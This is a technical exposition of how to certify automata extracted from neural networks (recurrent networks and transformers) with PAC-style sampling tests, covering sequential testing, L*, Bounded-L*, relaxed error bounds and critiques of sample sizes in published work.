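With unlimited checks, the guarantee disappears completely. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average will repeatedly be further from the true value than any fixed multiple of its standard error. A tester who recalculates a bound meant for a fixed sample size after every draw, and stops as soon as it looks good enough, can therefore certify a model whose error is just above ε, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of draws allowed grows. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove such a result for all the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper and Pearson's, and note that this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of several published methods for estimating probabilities in systems with unknown behaviour.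 Budde and colleagues found the same flaw in UPPAAL SMC, a statistical model checker that in 2024 recalculated a Clopper–Pearson interval as samples came in and stopped once it was narrow enough.

One remedy is to decide in advance when to check and to divide δ among the checks. With three checks at δ/3 each, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, which is at most δ. The first check then needs 408 agreeing inputs instead of 299.

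If the number of checks has no limit, their shares of δ must still add up to at most δ. With a check every 100 draws, halving the share each time prevents the bound from approaching zero. The i-th check gets a share of δ/2^i, and the exact bound with no disagreements is 1 − (δ/2^i)^(1/(100i)), which never falls below 0.69%, however many agreeing inputs the tester sees. Kueffner and colleagues prove that all the usual intervals stop shrinking in this way if checks are evenly spaced and their shares fall geometrically. Shares of δ/(i(i + 1)) also add up to δ, but they fall slowly enough for the bound to approach zero. Alternatively, the tester can space the checks further and further apart.

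Another option is to allocate part of δ to a small first sample, use it to get a rough range for d, and then calculate the size of a second sample from the worst rate in that range. Budde and colleagues note that this is sound and usually requires fewer samples than planning for the worst rate overall.

A tester who wants to check after every draw needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. To certify ε = 0.01 with a betting-style test, the tester starts with a score of 1 and bets that the true disagreement rate is lower, say 0.1%. After each agreement, the tester multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, the ratio of the probabilities of agreement at rates of 0.1% and 1%. After each disagreement, the tester multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score cannot grow on average, so by Ville's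 inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the test runs. With δ = 0.05, the tester can therefore certify the model as soon as the score reaches 20.

This happens after 332 draws with no disagreements, 587 with one, and 842 with two. The corresponding fixed-size tests need 299, 473 and 628, so being able to check at any time takes 33 extra draws for a perfect model and more for an imperfect one. The score is the likelihood ratio from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, whose full form also has a lower limit at which the tester gives up on the model. A model with a disagreement rate between 0.1% and 1% meets the claim but may take a long time to pass, or may never pass. Kueffner and colleagues avoid guessing a rate in advance by using the results so far to recalculate it before each draw.

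### Checking a published test

Hong and colleagues published an equivalence test in November 2025 and corrected several details in October 2026, when they also retitled their paper *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*. The models that they extract are register automata, finite automata that can also store a few numbers from a sequence and compare later numbers with them. They use the letter ε for the failure probability. With δ in that role, as above, the test has three steps:

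1. Choose an agreement threshold p, a margin γ and a failure probability δ.
2. Draw m = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) fresh sequences from D, rounding up.
3. Accept the automaton if it disagrees with the network on at most m(1 − p) of them, rounding down.

Their theorem states that an accepted automaton agrees with the network with probability at least p − γ on inputs from D. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality directly. An automaton passes only if its observed disagreement rate is at most 1 − p. If its true rate is above 1 − p + γ, the observed rate must therefore be more than γ too low, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof gives only the usual PAC guarantee, although the theorem's wording could suggest that at least a fraction 1 − δ of accepted automata are good.

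The experiments use γ = δ = 0.05, for which the formula gives 600 samples. The 2025 version used 738, which comes from the two-sided formula, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The guarantee still holds, because the extra samples lower the one-sided failure probability from 5% to 2.5%. In the revised version, the test uses 600 samples, and 738 is the size of a separate training sample, with 369 positive and 369 negative sequences.

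The threshold p matters more. The 2025 version printed p = 0.05, which would let an automaton pass with 570 disagreements in 600 samples and would guarantee an agreement of at least p − γ = 0. The revised version uses p = 0.95, the only value that makes sense. It permits 30 disagreements and guarantees an agreement of at least 90%, which is the 95% required in the sample minus the margin γ.

The first accuracy table in the 2025 version was no evidence for the theorem's claim, because Hong and colleagues had measured accuracy on the same sample they used to build the automata. The revised table uses a separate test sample. The automata score at least 99.4% on 17 of the 18 artificial languages and 79.0% on the other, which requires even numbers of both symbols. Both networks for that language scored 100%, and the revised paper attributes the low score to the learner's search getting stuck in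 a local optimum. Hong and colleagues had also changed the learning algorithm, so the difference between the two tables doesn't show how much the first one overstated accuracy. The revised table measures how well the automata classify the languages, not how well they match the networks. The equivalence test measures fidelity, and in it the accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the samples, with a median of 99.6%.

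The test is valid but uses more samples than necessary. The table compares four tests that each certify a fidelity of at least 90% with δ = 0.05.

| Samples | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 10% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 4.2% | 21% |
| 120 | 6 | 3.8% | 61% |
| 600 (Hong and colleagues) | 30 | 0.0006% | 55% |
| 600 | 47 | 4.1% | 99.9% |

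By Hoeffding's inequality, an automaton with a 10% disagreement rate passes at most 5% of the time. The actual probability is about six in a million, so the limit of 30 disagreements in 600 samples is far stricter than the claim requires. By the exact bound, the tester could allow 47 disagreements, and an automaton with a 5% rate would almost always pass instead of failing nearly half the time. If queries to the network are limited, a test with 120 samples and at most 6 disagreements supports the same claim and accepts the automaton with a 5% rate slightly more often than the published test does.

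A tester who keeps the 600 samples and the limit of 30 can instead make a stronger claim. With 30 disagreements, the exact bound on the disagreement rate is 6.7% rather than 10%. With 3 disagreements, which is close to the median among the accepted automata, the bound is 1.3%. These bounds hold for one test of one automaton. Hong and colleagues allow up to ten rounds of testing and correction in each extraction, so a claim about the whole process needs a smaller δ in each round.

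## Testing repeatedly while the model is being extracted

Extraction rarely produces the right model at the first attempt. When a candidate fails its test, the learner uses the counterexample to build another, which must also be tested, so a single run may contain ten or twenty tests. Most methods that learn a DFA from queries organise this loop with L\*, which Angluin published in 1987, or with one of its descendants. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues write in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) that such algorithms completely dominate the field.

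### How L\* builds a DFA

L\* stores the network's outputs in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a string and each column to a suffix. Each cell holds the network's output on the row's string followed by the column's suffix, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A row therefore records which of the tested continuations of its string the network accepts. If two strings have identical rows, L\* treats them as leading to the same state.

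The upper part of the table holds the strings that stand for states, and the lower part holds each of those strings extended by each symbol of the alphabet. Mayr and colleagues set out the two conditions that the table must meet before L\* can read a DFA off it:

- The table is *closed* if every lower row also occurs in the upper part. If one doesn't, some transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks, and L\* moves that string up.
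- The table is *consistent* if any two upper strings with equal rows still have equal rows after both are extended by the same symbol. If they don't, the two strings belong to different states, and L\* adds a column that separates them.

The states of the DFA are the distinct upper rows. The row of the empty string, λ, is the start state, and a state accepts if its entry in the λ column is 1. From the state of a string u, the symbol s leads to the state whose row equals that of u followed by s. Closedness ensures that every transition has a destination, and consistency ensures that it has only one.

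Suppose a network accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of a's is divisible by three. L\* starts with λ in the upper part of the table, a and b in the lower part, and λ as the only column. The network accepts λ and b but rejects a, so the table isn't closed. L\* moves a up and adds aa and ab below, both of which the network rejects. The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives a two-state DFA that accepts until it reads an a and rejects from then on.

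This candidate rejects aaa, which the network accepts. L\* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, and their one-symbol extensions to the lower part. Now a and aa have the same row because the network rejects both, but appending a to each gives aa, which the network rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. The table is inconsistent, so L\* adds the suffix a as a second column.

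| Part | String | λ | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | a | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | aa | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | aaa | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | b | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | ab | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | aab | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | aaaa | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | aaab | 1 | 0 |

The upper part of the table has three distinct rows, so the resulting DFA has three states arranged in a cycle. It moves to the next state on each a, stays where it is on each b, and accepts exactly the network's language. Filling the table required querying the network on only 14 different strings. Testing the two candidates by sampling takes far more queries than building them.

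A random test would probably not find aaa. If D is uniform over strings of length ten, about a third of the draws are counterexamples to the two-state DFA, but each has ten symbols, and L\* puts every prefix into the table. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a variant that runs a binary search along the counterexample for a step where the candidate goes wrong, then adds only one row and one column. For a counterexample of 1,000 symbols, the search takes about ten membership queries.

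The notes also prove that the number of equivalence queries is at most the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. Each counterexample adds at least one state, and two strings with different rows can't share a state in any correct DFA. However, a new state may not improve the candidate's answers. In the notes' example, the language consists of strings whose number of b's leaves a remainder of three when divided by four. The first two candidates both reject every string, so bbb is a counterexample to both. With this variant, old counterexamples are worth trying on each new candidate before drawing a sample, because rejecting a candidate this way uses up none of δ.

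### Why each candidate needs a stricter test

A corrected candidate is a different model with its own disagreement rate. The correction may fix the counterexample and also change the answers on infinitely many other strings, for better or worse. The tester therefore needs a fresh sample for each corrected candidate, and each test adds another chance of a false certificate.

For example, a tester might check each candidate with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which requires 300 inputs without a disagreement, and stop at the first candidate that passes. As with repeated checks of a single model, the *union bound* says that the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the tests' failure probabilities, which is 0.5 for ten tests. The exact worst case is a little lower. If all ten candidates have disagreement rates just above 1%, the probability that they are all rejected is 0.95¹⁰, or about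 60%, so the chance of a false certificate is about 40%.

Most runs are less risky than this because early candidates are usually very poor. The two-state DFA above, which is wrong on a third of the strings of length ten, has almost no chance of passing a test of 300 draws. The risk comes from a long series of candidates whose error is only slightly above the allowed limit, and a tester can't know in advance whether a network will produce such a series.

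Angluin dealt with this by letting the sample grow from one equivalence query to the next. In the schedule that Mayr and colleagues use, the i-th test may fail with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These shares are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, and they never add up to more than δ, however many tests the run needs. A candidate whose disagreement rate exceeds ε passes a test of mᵢ inputs with probability at most e^(−εmᵢ). The test therefore stays within its share if

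e^(−εmᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ,

and solving for the sample size gives

mᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

The bound holds for any candidate the learner fixes before the tester draws the next sample, even if that candidate depends on earlier samples.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first three tests take 369, 439 and 508 inputs, and each later test takes about 69 more than the one before. Ten tests need at most 6,813 inputs in total, and usually fewer, because a test can end at its first disagreement.

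Halving the share each time is simple, but in long runs it needs more inputs than using shares of δ/(i(i + 1)), which shrink more slowly. If the tester sets a limit of ten tests before starting, every test can have a share of δ/10. The table gives the sample sizes for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Test | Share δ/2ⁱ | Share δ/(i(i + 1)) | Share δ/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 369 | 530 |
| 2 | 439 | 479 | 530 |
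| 3 | 508 | 549 | 530 |
| 5 | 647 | 640 | 530 |
| 10 | 993 | 770 | 530 |
| 20 | 1,686 | 904 | – |
| 100 | 7,232 | 1,222 | – |

The halving schedule requires no more samples than the slower one in each of the first four tests, but more in every later test. The slower schedule is therefore better for a network that probably needs dozens of corrections.

Hong and colleagues instead calculate one sample size and use it for every candidate. Their theorem covers a single test, so over ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the union bound only limits the chance that the run ends in a false guarantee to 50%. This matters little in their case because their limit of 30 disagreements in 600 samples is strict. Even over ten rounds, the probability of accepting an automaton with a 10% disagreement rate is at most about six in 100,000.

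Repetition does matter for a sharper claim, because the exact bound of 6.7% for 30 disagreements covers only one test. To cover ten rounds, the tester has to calculate the bound at δ = 0.005, which gives about 7.8%. A loop that reuses the 300-input test without disagreements has no spare margin, so the full 40% worst case applies.

### What smaller values of ε and δ cost in practice

Mayr and colleagues measured this drawback in 2021 on a recurrent network. They had trained it on 500,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, each an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the letter c, and it classified another 50,000 strings without error. Every extraction ended with a candidate model that agreed with the network on every string in the last sample.

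| ε | δ | Inputs in the last test (mean) | Mean time | Shortest and longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 1,899 | 3.1 s | 2.0 s, 7.2 s |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 20,093 | 6.0 s | 3.7 s, 10.4 s |
| 0.00005 | 0.005 | 203,007 | 10.0 s | 8.0 s, 30.5 s |
| 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 249,059 | 9.9 s | 8.1 s, 36.6 s |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 295,111 | 12.2 s | 9.6 s, 41.9 s |

Making ε a hundred times smaller multiplied the size of the last test by 107, to 203,007 queries. Making δ a hundred times smaller as well added only 92,104 queries, or 45%. As with a single test, tightening the error bound takes far more extra queries than raising the confidence.

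The sizes also show how many candidates each run needed. In the last three rows they equal the size of the seventh test to the unit. In the first row, the mean of 1,899 fits nineteen runs that ended with the sixth test and one that ended with the seventh; in the second row, three runs ended with the sixth and seventeen with the seventh. A smaller ε therefore changed the extraction itself, because the larger samples caught rarer counterexamples and forced another correction. (Mayr and colleagues give the number of runs as five per setting, but the figures fit twenty. Five runs that took between 8.0 and 30.5 seconds could not average less than 12.5.)

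Running time roughly tripled from the first row to the third, a much smaller increase than in the number of inputs. The network was tiny, with a three-dimensional recurrent state, so queries took almost no time. If each query took a hundredth of a second, the last test would take 19 seconds in the first row and 34 minutes in the third.

On a small network, extraction time seems to depend more on which counterexamples turn up and how far they enlarge the table than on the number of inputs tested. Mayr and colleagues extracted DFAs from a network that had learned the click sequences of an online shop. With δ = 0.01, the last test used 863 inputs at ε = 0.01, 8,487 at ε = 0.001 and 83,482 at ε = 0.0001. Extraction was slowest at the loosest setting, ε = 0.01, with a mean time of 36 seconds, compared with 8 seconds at ε = 0.001 and 31 seconds at ε = 0.0001.

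### From recurrent networks to transformers

The black-box method that Mayr and Yovine developed for recurrent networks in 2018 also works on transformers. Muškardin and colleagues had run black-box extraction on transformers by 2023, and several other groups have done so since.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used L\* on one-layer transformers. A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can carry any label instead of just accept or reject, so the cells of the table hold labels. Adriaensen and Maene kept the table but replaced the random sample with a comparison against a partition of the transformer's internal activations, which gives no PAC guarantee. They recovered the intended machine in all three runs for five of their seven languages.

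Their results for parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, show why the type of check matters. Two of the three extractions finished within a quarter of a second, without reaching the time limit. But on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time on average, which is about chance level. The transformers had trained on 32-symbol strings and didn't generalise to longer ones. A random test on the long strings would have rejected such machines after a few samples.

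In 2025, Hong and colleagues applied sampled tests to transformers and to LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Their transformers failed to learn two of the 18 languages. Both languages require counting, one of them modulo three, as in the example above. L\* learns such languages easily, but it can only recover what the network has learned.

da Silva and Yovine brought the growing schedule itself to a transformer in November 2026, with random trees in place of random strings. Their experiments on artificial targets used ε = δ = 0.005, but because each query to the transformer was expensive, they relaxed both to 0.05 for it. Under the formula, this reduces the first test from 1,199 inputs to 74. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, since it allows disagreement on one tree in twenty instead of one in 200.

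*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with running totals can exactly compute the attention mechanism of decoder-only transformers, the kind that generate text. It then uses spectral methods instead of L\* to extract an automaton with numerical weights from that network. A separate black-box test determines whether the automaton is accepted as a substitute for the model.

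### What it means when the extraction stops

When L\* stops because a candidate has passed its test in the growing schedule, the usual PAC guarantee applies to that candidate, with δ covering the whole run. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at the candidate or on whether the network's language is regular (recognised exactly by some DFA).

The run is sure to stop only if the target language is regular. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) explain in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* that the smallest DFA has one state for each Myhill–Nerode class of prefixes. If there are n classes, L\* needs at most n candidates, and the nth, if reached, is exactly right and must pass. If there are infinitely many classes, every candidate is wrong on some string, and the learner can keep adding states forever.

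The fact that extraction stops doesn't show that the language is regular. Mayr and colleagues trained their bracket network on a language that no DFA recognises, and the network made no errors in validation, yet every extraction passed by about the seventh test. This is probably because each correction left only rarer disagreements, such as those on more deeply nested strings, so the disagreement rate fell faster than the sample size grew.

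High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a run will stop. In 2025, Hong and colleagues trained networks to recognise sequences of numbers with three peaks. The LSTM scored 100% and the transformer 99.2%, yet their L\*-style learner kept expanding its hypothesis without end. They say this happened because the networks didn't respect a symmetry that every register automaton's language has, and because the learner queried sequences unlike the training data. L\* chooses the strings in its table without regard to D, so it can add states for behaviour that users will almost never see.

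Scattered errors cause a similar problem. Ye and colleagues built a noisy device by inverting each of a DFA's answers with a small probability. They proved that the resulting language is almost surely not recursively enumerable, meaning no program can list its strings, so it is not regular. Their version of the algorithm therefore limits the number of rounds. With this limit, the extracted DFA was very often closer to the original DFA than the noisy device was. But when they added structured errors, determined by a counting machine, the extracted DFA stayed closer to the noisy device.

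Because each test uses more inputs than the last, such networks become harder to certify as the run goes on. Suppose the network behaves like a small DFA except for errors on 0.5% of inputs, and that ε is 0.01. The small DFA satisfies the claim, since its error rate is half of ε. But with δ = 0.05, it has only a 16% chance of passing the first test, which uses 369 inputs, and would have less than a 1% chance of passing the tenth, which uses 993. Even if every later candidate were just as good, the probability that none ever passes would be about 57%.

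## When extraction stops before the test is passed

An extraction run may never pass its test, so it needs another way to end. In 2018, Mayr and Yovine introduced Bounded-L\*, a version of L\* that limits the number of states in the DFA and the length of the strings it may query. Their later experiments also set a time limit. A run that reaches a limit can leave the tester with a model that disagreed with the network on k of the μ inputs in its last test. The 18,300-state DFA from the 2023 TAYSIR contest, for example, never passed its PAC test. The tester still needs to know how closely such a model approximates the network, because a model that fails on five of 1,476 inputs may still be close.

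### How the limits work

Bounded-L\* builds and tests each candidate DFA as L\* does. If the candidate passes, the run ends with the usual guarantee, even if the DFA exceeds the state limit. If it fails, the learner uses the counterexample and continues as long as the DFA is below the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the failed DFA with its counterexample. A single correction can add several states, so the returned DFA may exceed the limit. Mayr's 2019 automata with 11 to 13 states came from runs with a limit of ten. The limit on query length can also interrupt the learner while it is filling the table. The algorithm then returns the previous DFA, which has already failed its test.

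Raising the limits may not help. Even if the network's language is not regular, a DFA that memorises the network's answers on enough of the likeliest strings always meets the error bound, but it may be far too large to build. Mayr's argument that no suitable DFA need exist for a non-regular language is therefore too pessimistic.

The same difficulty arises in later work on automata that assign probabilities to strings. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) proposed a PAC method for extracting these automata. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) describes a learner that stores its observations in a tree and returns an early model after extending the tree a set number of times. Alternatively, it suggests a time limit or a cap on the total probability of the strings queried.

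### The relaxed bound and its proof

In 2021, Mayr and colleagues proved a weaker bound for models that fail their last test. Let d be the disagreement rate of the i-th candidate. As before, the size μ of its test satisfies e^(−εμ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ. The probability of exactly k disagreements is

C(μ,k) · dᵏ · (1 − d)^(μ−k),

where the binomial coefficient C(μ,k) counts the ways to choose which k of the μ inputs show a disagreement. The proof simplifies this in four steps:

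1. Drop the factor dᵏ, which is at most 1.
2. Replace (1 − d)^(μ−k) with e^(−d(μ−k)), which is at least as large.
3. Require the result, C(μ,k) · e^(−d(μ−k)), to be at most e^(−εμ), and therefore at most δ/2ⁱ.
4. Take logarithms and solve for d.

This gives the bound

φᵢ(k) = (με + ln C(μ,k)) / (μ − k).

If d is larger than φᵢ(k), the i-th test has a probability of at most δ/2ⁱ of producing exactly k disagreements, and these probabilities add up to less than δ over the whole run. The theorem's bound on d is the largest φᵢ(k) for i from 1 to n, where n is the limit on states. With no disagreements, the formula gives ε.

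If ε = δ = 0.005 and a run stops after its third test, which has 1,476 inputs, then mε is 7.38. For one disagreement, the logarithm of the binomial coefficient is 7.30 and the bound is 14.68/1,475, or about 0.010. For five, the logarithm is 31.7 and the bound is about 0.027. The certified rate is therefore about twice ε with one disagreement and more than five times ε with five.

Taking the maximum makes these figures slightly worse. For a given k, φᵢ(k) falls as the sample grows, so the maximum is always at the first test. With 1,199 inputs, the bounds are 0.011 and 0.031. But the proof doesn't need the maximum, because each test has its own share of δ, so a tester can use the value for the test at which the run stopped.

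The theorem corrects an earlier formula, which *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) applied to each finished run. That formula has ln(1/δ) in place of με, so it assigns all of δ to the last test and none to the others. On the network with one type of bracket, it gave an average bound of 0.0028 for runs with ε = 0.005, although each run contained about six tests.

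### What the dropped factor costs

For five disagreements in a single test of 1,476 inputs, the exact binomial bound is about 0.010, compared with 0.027 from the relaxed formula. The difference is mainly because the proof drops the term dᵏ. At a disagreement rate of 2.7%, d⁵ is about one in 70 million, so the proof overstates the probability of five disagreements by a factor of about 70 million. Restoring d⁵ lowers the bound to about 0.011. Most of the remaining difference is because the third test has only an eighth of δ, while the exact bound for a single test uses all of it.

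Mayr also considered keeping ε fixed and reporting a larger failure probability instead. With one disagreement in 1,476 inputs and ε = 0.005, Mayr's calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.93, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.0052, close to the δ that the tester asked for. With two disagreements, Mayr's calculation gives 686, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

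For a given model, a larger sample doesn't bring the relaxed bound to zero, because k, the number of disagreements, grows roughly in proportion to the sample. Mayr notes that the bound would approach zero if k stayed fixed. If the model keeps disagreeing on 5 inputs in every 1,476, or 0.34%, the relaxed bound levels off at about 2.3%, even if ε shrinks as the sample grows. The exact bound approaches 0.34%.

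Measurements on separate samples also suggest that the relaxed bound is loose. Mayr's automata with 11 to 13 states all came from runs that hit the state limit at ε = δ = 0.05, yet their measured errors were all within the original bound. On another network, 20 runs with a limit on query length produced 11 different DFAs with 4 to 27 states, all of which differed from the network on more than 5% of the test strings. Reaching a limit is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is good enough.

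### When the data determine k

The proof treats the number of disagreements, k, as fixed in advance, but in a real run it depends on the sample. A false guarantee can arise at different values of k, so its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of these cases. The proof limits each of them to δ, which doesn't limit their sum to δ.

The dropped factor almost closes this gap. With dᵏ restored, the i-th test has a probability of at most dᵏ · δ/2ⁱ of producing a false guarantee with exactly k disagreements. Adding over all k gives

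(δ/2ⁱ)(1 + d + d² + …) = (δ/2ⁱ) / (1 − d).

For a candidate that disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the failure probability is therefore at most 1.053 times the test's share of δ. The factor rises to 2 for a candidate that is wrong on half of all inputs, although such a candidate is very unlikely to produce so few disagreements. The proof supports slightly less confidence than the theorem states, but the theorem's bounds are so loose that this hardly matters in practice. The exact binomial bound does not have this gap because it is calculated for k or fewer disagreements.

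### Why a stricter request can give a weaker guarantee

Mayr and colleagues applied the relaxed bound to two recurrent networks in 2021. One had learned strings with round and square brackets, and classified 99.65% of 50,000 validation strings correctly. The other had learned valid sequences of actions in a car's cruise controller, and was 99.91% accurate. Extraction was limited to 300 seconds for the bracket network and 200 seconds for the cruise controller network. The table compares the average bounds with those in the 2020 paper.

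| Network | ε requested | Inputs in the last test (mean) | Bound reported in 2020 | Bound reported in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of bracket | 0.005 | 1,795 | 0.003 | 0.0056 |
| Two types of bracket | 0.0005 | 18,222 | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| Two types of bracket | 0.00005 | 186,372 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Cruise controller | 0.01 | 808 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| Cruise controller | 0.001 | 8,071 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
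| Cruise controller | 0.0001 | – | – | – |

In the 2021 figures, requesting an error bound 100 times smaller on the bracket network produced a guarantee about 29 times weaker. On the cruise controller, requesting a bound ten times smaller made the guarantee three times weaker, and every run at the strictest setting timed out. The state limit, rather than the time limit, probably ended the failed runs on the bracket network, since the slowest run at the strictest setting took only 140 seconds. On the cruise controller, four of the five runs at ε = 0.01 finished in time but exceeded the state limit, and some of the resulting DFAs later produced false alarms about the network's safety.

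Each average combines runs that passed, which contribute ε, with runs that failed, which contribute a larger bound. For example, 20 runs would average 0.0056, the value in the first row, if 18 passed and two ended with one disagreement each. At stricter settings, the tests are larger and detect rarer disagreements, so fewer runs pass.

Suppose a candidate's true disagreement rate is 0.1%. With ε = 0.005, it has a 23% chance of passing the third test, and if it passes, the tester can certify 0.5%. With ε = 0.0005, the third test has 14,756 inputs, and the candidate will probably disagree on about 15 of them. If the run stops there, the relaxed formula gives 0.84%, so the stricter request produces a weaker guarantee for the same DFA despite using ten times as much data. The exact bound at the same share of δ is 0.22%, so the reversal here comes entirely from the relaxed formula.

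The size of the effect in the 2021 figures is doubtful. The running times and sample sizes are identical to those in the 2020 paper, so the two papers almost certainly report the same runs. Yet the 2020 bounds do not increase steadily on the bracket network, and they decrease on the cruise controller. Taking the maximum over all tests explains a factor of about 1.5, but the bounds at the stricter settings differ between the two papers by factors of about 7 to 80. Neither paper gives the individual values of k needed to tell which figures are right.

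### Freezing the model and testing it once

A tester can avoid the relaxed bound by ending the extraction and testing the final model once on a fresh sample. The exact binomial bound then gives an upper bound on the model's disagreement rate for any number of observed disagreements, although it may be too high to be useful. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends this kind of bound for reporting classifier results.

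The table shows what a tester could certify after a run with ε = δ = 0.005 that ended with five disagreements in its third test. The last two rows assume the model disagrees about as often on the fresh sample.

| Method | Extra queries | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 theorem, with the maximum over all tests | 0 | 3.1% |
| Relaxed formula for the third test | 0 | 2.7% |
| Exact bound for the third test, at δ/8 | 0 | 1.2% |
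| Fresh sample of 1,476, five disagreements | 1,476 | 0.96% |
| Fresh sample of 14,756, 50 disagreements | 14,756 | 0.48% |

Replacing the relaxed formula with the exact bound more than halves the certified error rate and requires no new samples. A fresh sample of the same size as the last test's lowers the rate only slightly further, so a new sample is mainly worth drawing if it is larger.

The first three methods also require the tester to run every test to the end, even after finding a counterexample. They need k from the last test, and with a time limit nobody knows in advance which test that will be. If the guarantee will come from a fresh sample instead, every test during extraction can stop at its first disagreement. For a candidate that is wrong on 1% of inputs, finding the first disagreement takes 100 draws on average, compared with 14,756 for the full third test at ε = 0.0005.

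A final test that allows up to five disagreements needs about 2,830 fresh inputs to certify a disagreement rate of at most 0.5% with δ = 0.005. An extracted model with a true disagreement rate of 0.1% would pass this test 93% of the time.

The fresh test can use all of δ only if the tester claims no guarantee from the tests during extraction. Those tests then serve only to find counterexamples and don't need a growing schedule. If the tester accepts any model that passes during extraction and uses the fresh test only as a fallback, the two stages must share δ. Splitting it equally raises the bound for five disagreements in 1,476 fresh inputs from 0.96% to about 1.0%. A tester who resumes extraction after a disappointing final test must also reserve part of δ for the next final test.

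An earlier model is sometimes a better one to freeze than the last. Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues (2014), in *Bigger is Not Always Better*, point out that a later L\* candidate can be larger and fit more observations than an earlier one, yet have a shorter counterexample. They modify L\* so that the length of the shortest counterexample never decreases. This doesn't ensure that the disagreement rate under D falls, because D may give little weight to short strings. A tester with several candidates can compare them on one sample, freeze the best and draw another sample for the guarantee. Using the same sample for both would favour a candidate that happened to do well on it.

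## Guarantees drawn from the training sample itself

If queries are scarce, a tester may prefer to use all of them for training instead of keeping some for a fresh test. The training sample can still provide a guarantee, but the tester then has to bound the chance that at least one of the bad models the learner could have returned fits the sample.

### One bound for a whole class

Let H be a finite class of models, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the standard argument, which extends the one for a single model:

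1. As in a fresh test, a model in H with a disagreement rate above ε agrees with the network on all m inputs with probability at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| such models. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them agrees on the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H that agrees with the network on the whole sample has a disagreement rate of at most ε. This holds regardless of how the learner chose among them. The formula for a fresh test is the special case in which H contains one model.

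The extra term in this bound is ln |H|. A DFA with n states over an alphabet of a symbols has n^(an) possible transition tables and 2ⁿ choices of accepting states. For ten states and two symbols, that makes about 10²³ machines, so ln |H| is only about 53. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the training sample must contain 5,598 strings, compared with 300 for a fresh test. The required number of strings grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. For four-state DFAs over the 28 symbols of the bracket networks, it is 16,104.

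The strings in L\*'s table don't count towards m, however many there are, because they are not random draws from D.

### When the network is not in the class

The textbook theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that some model in H agrees with the network on every input that D can produce. This is often false. For example, no ten-state DFA matches a network that has learned balanced brackets. But the three steps above don't use the assumption, so the bound holds for any model in H that fits the sample. Realizability only ensures that such a model exists. Without it, the learner may find no model that fits, in which case the bound can't be used.

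The *agnostic* version drops the assumption and works with observed disagreement rates. Combining Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's true rate exceeds its observed rate by more than γ if

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ²).

For the ten-state DFAs and a margin of one percentage point, this takes about 280,000 strings. A learner who wants a model whose error is within ε of the lowest in H needs more, because the sample may understate the chosen model's error and overstate the best one's. The usual bound, which follows from what Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call uniform convergence, is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or 1.13 million strings for ε = 0.01.

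The sample size of 1/ε² is a worst case. If some model in H rarely disagrees with the network, sharper inequalities bring the sample size back to roughly 1/ε. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses this to replace an ensemble of predictors with a single predictor from a simpler class. The ensemble may fall outside that class, but the class contains the true function, which differs from the ensemble only where the ensemble is wrong. The number of unlabelled prompts needed therefore grows as 1/ε.

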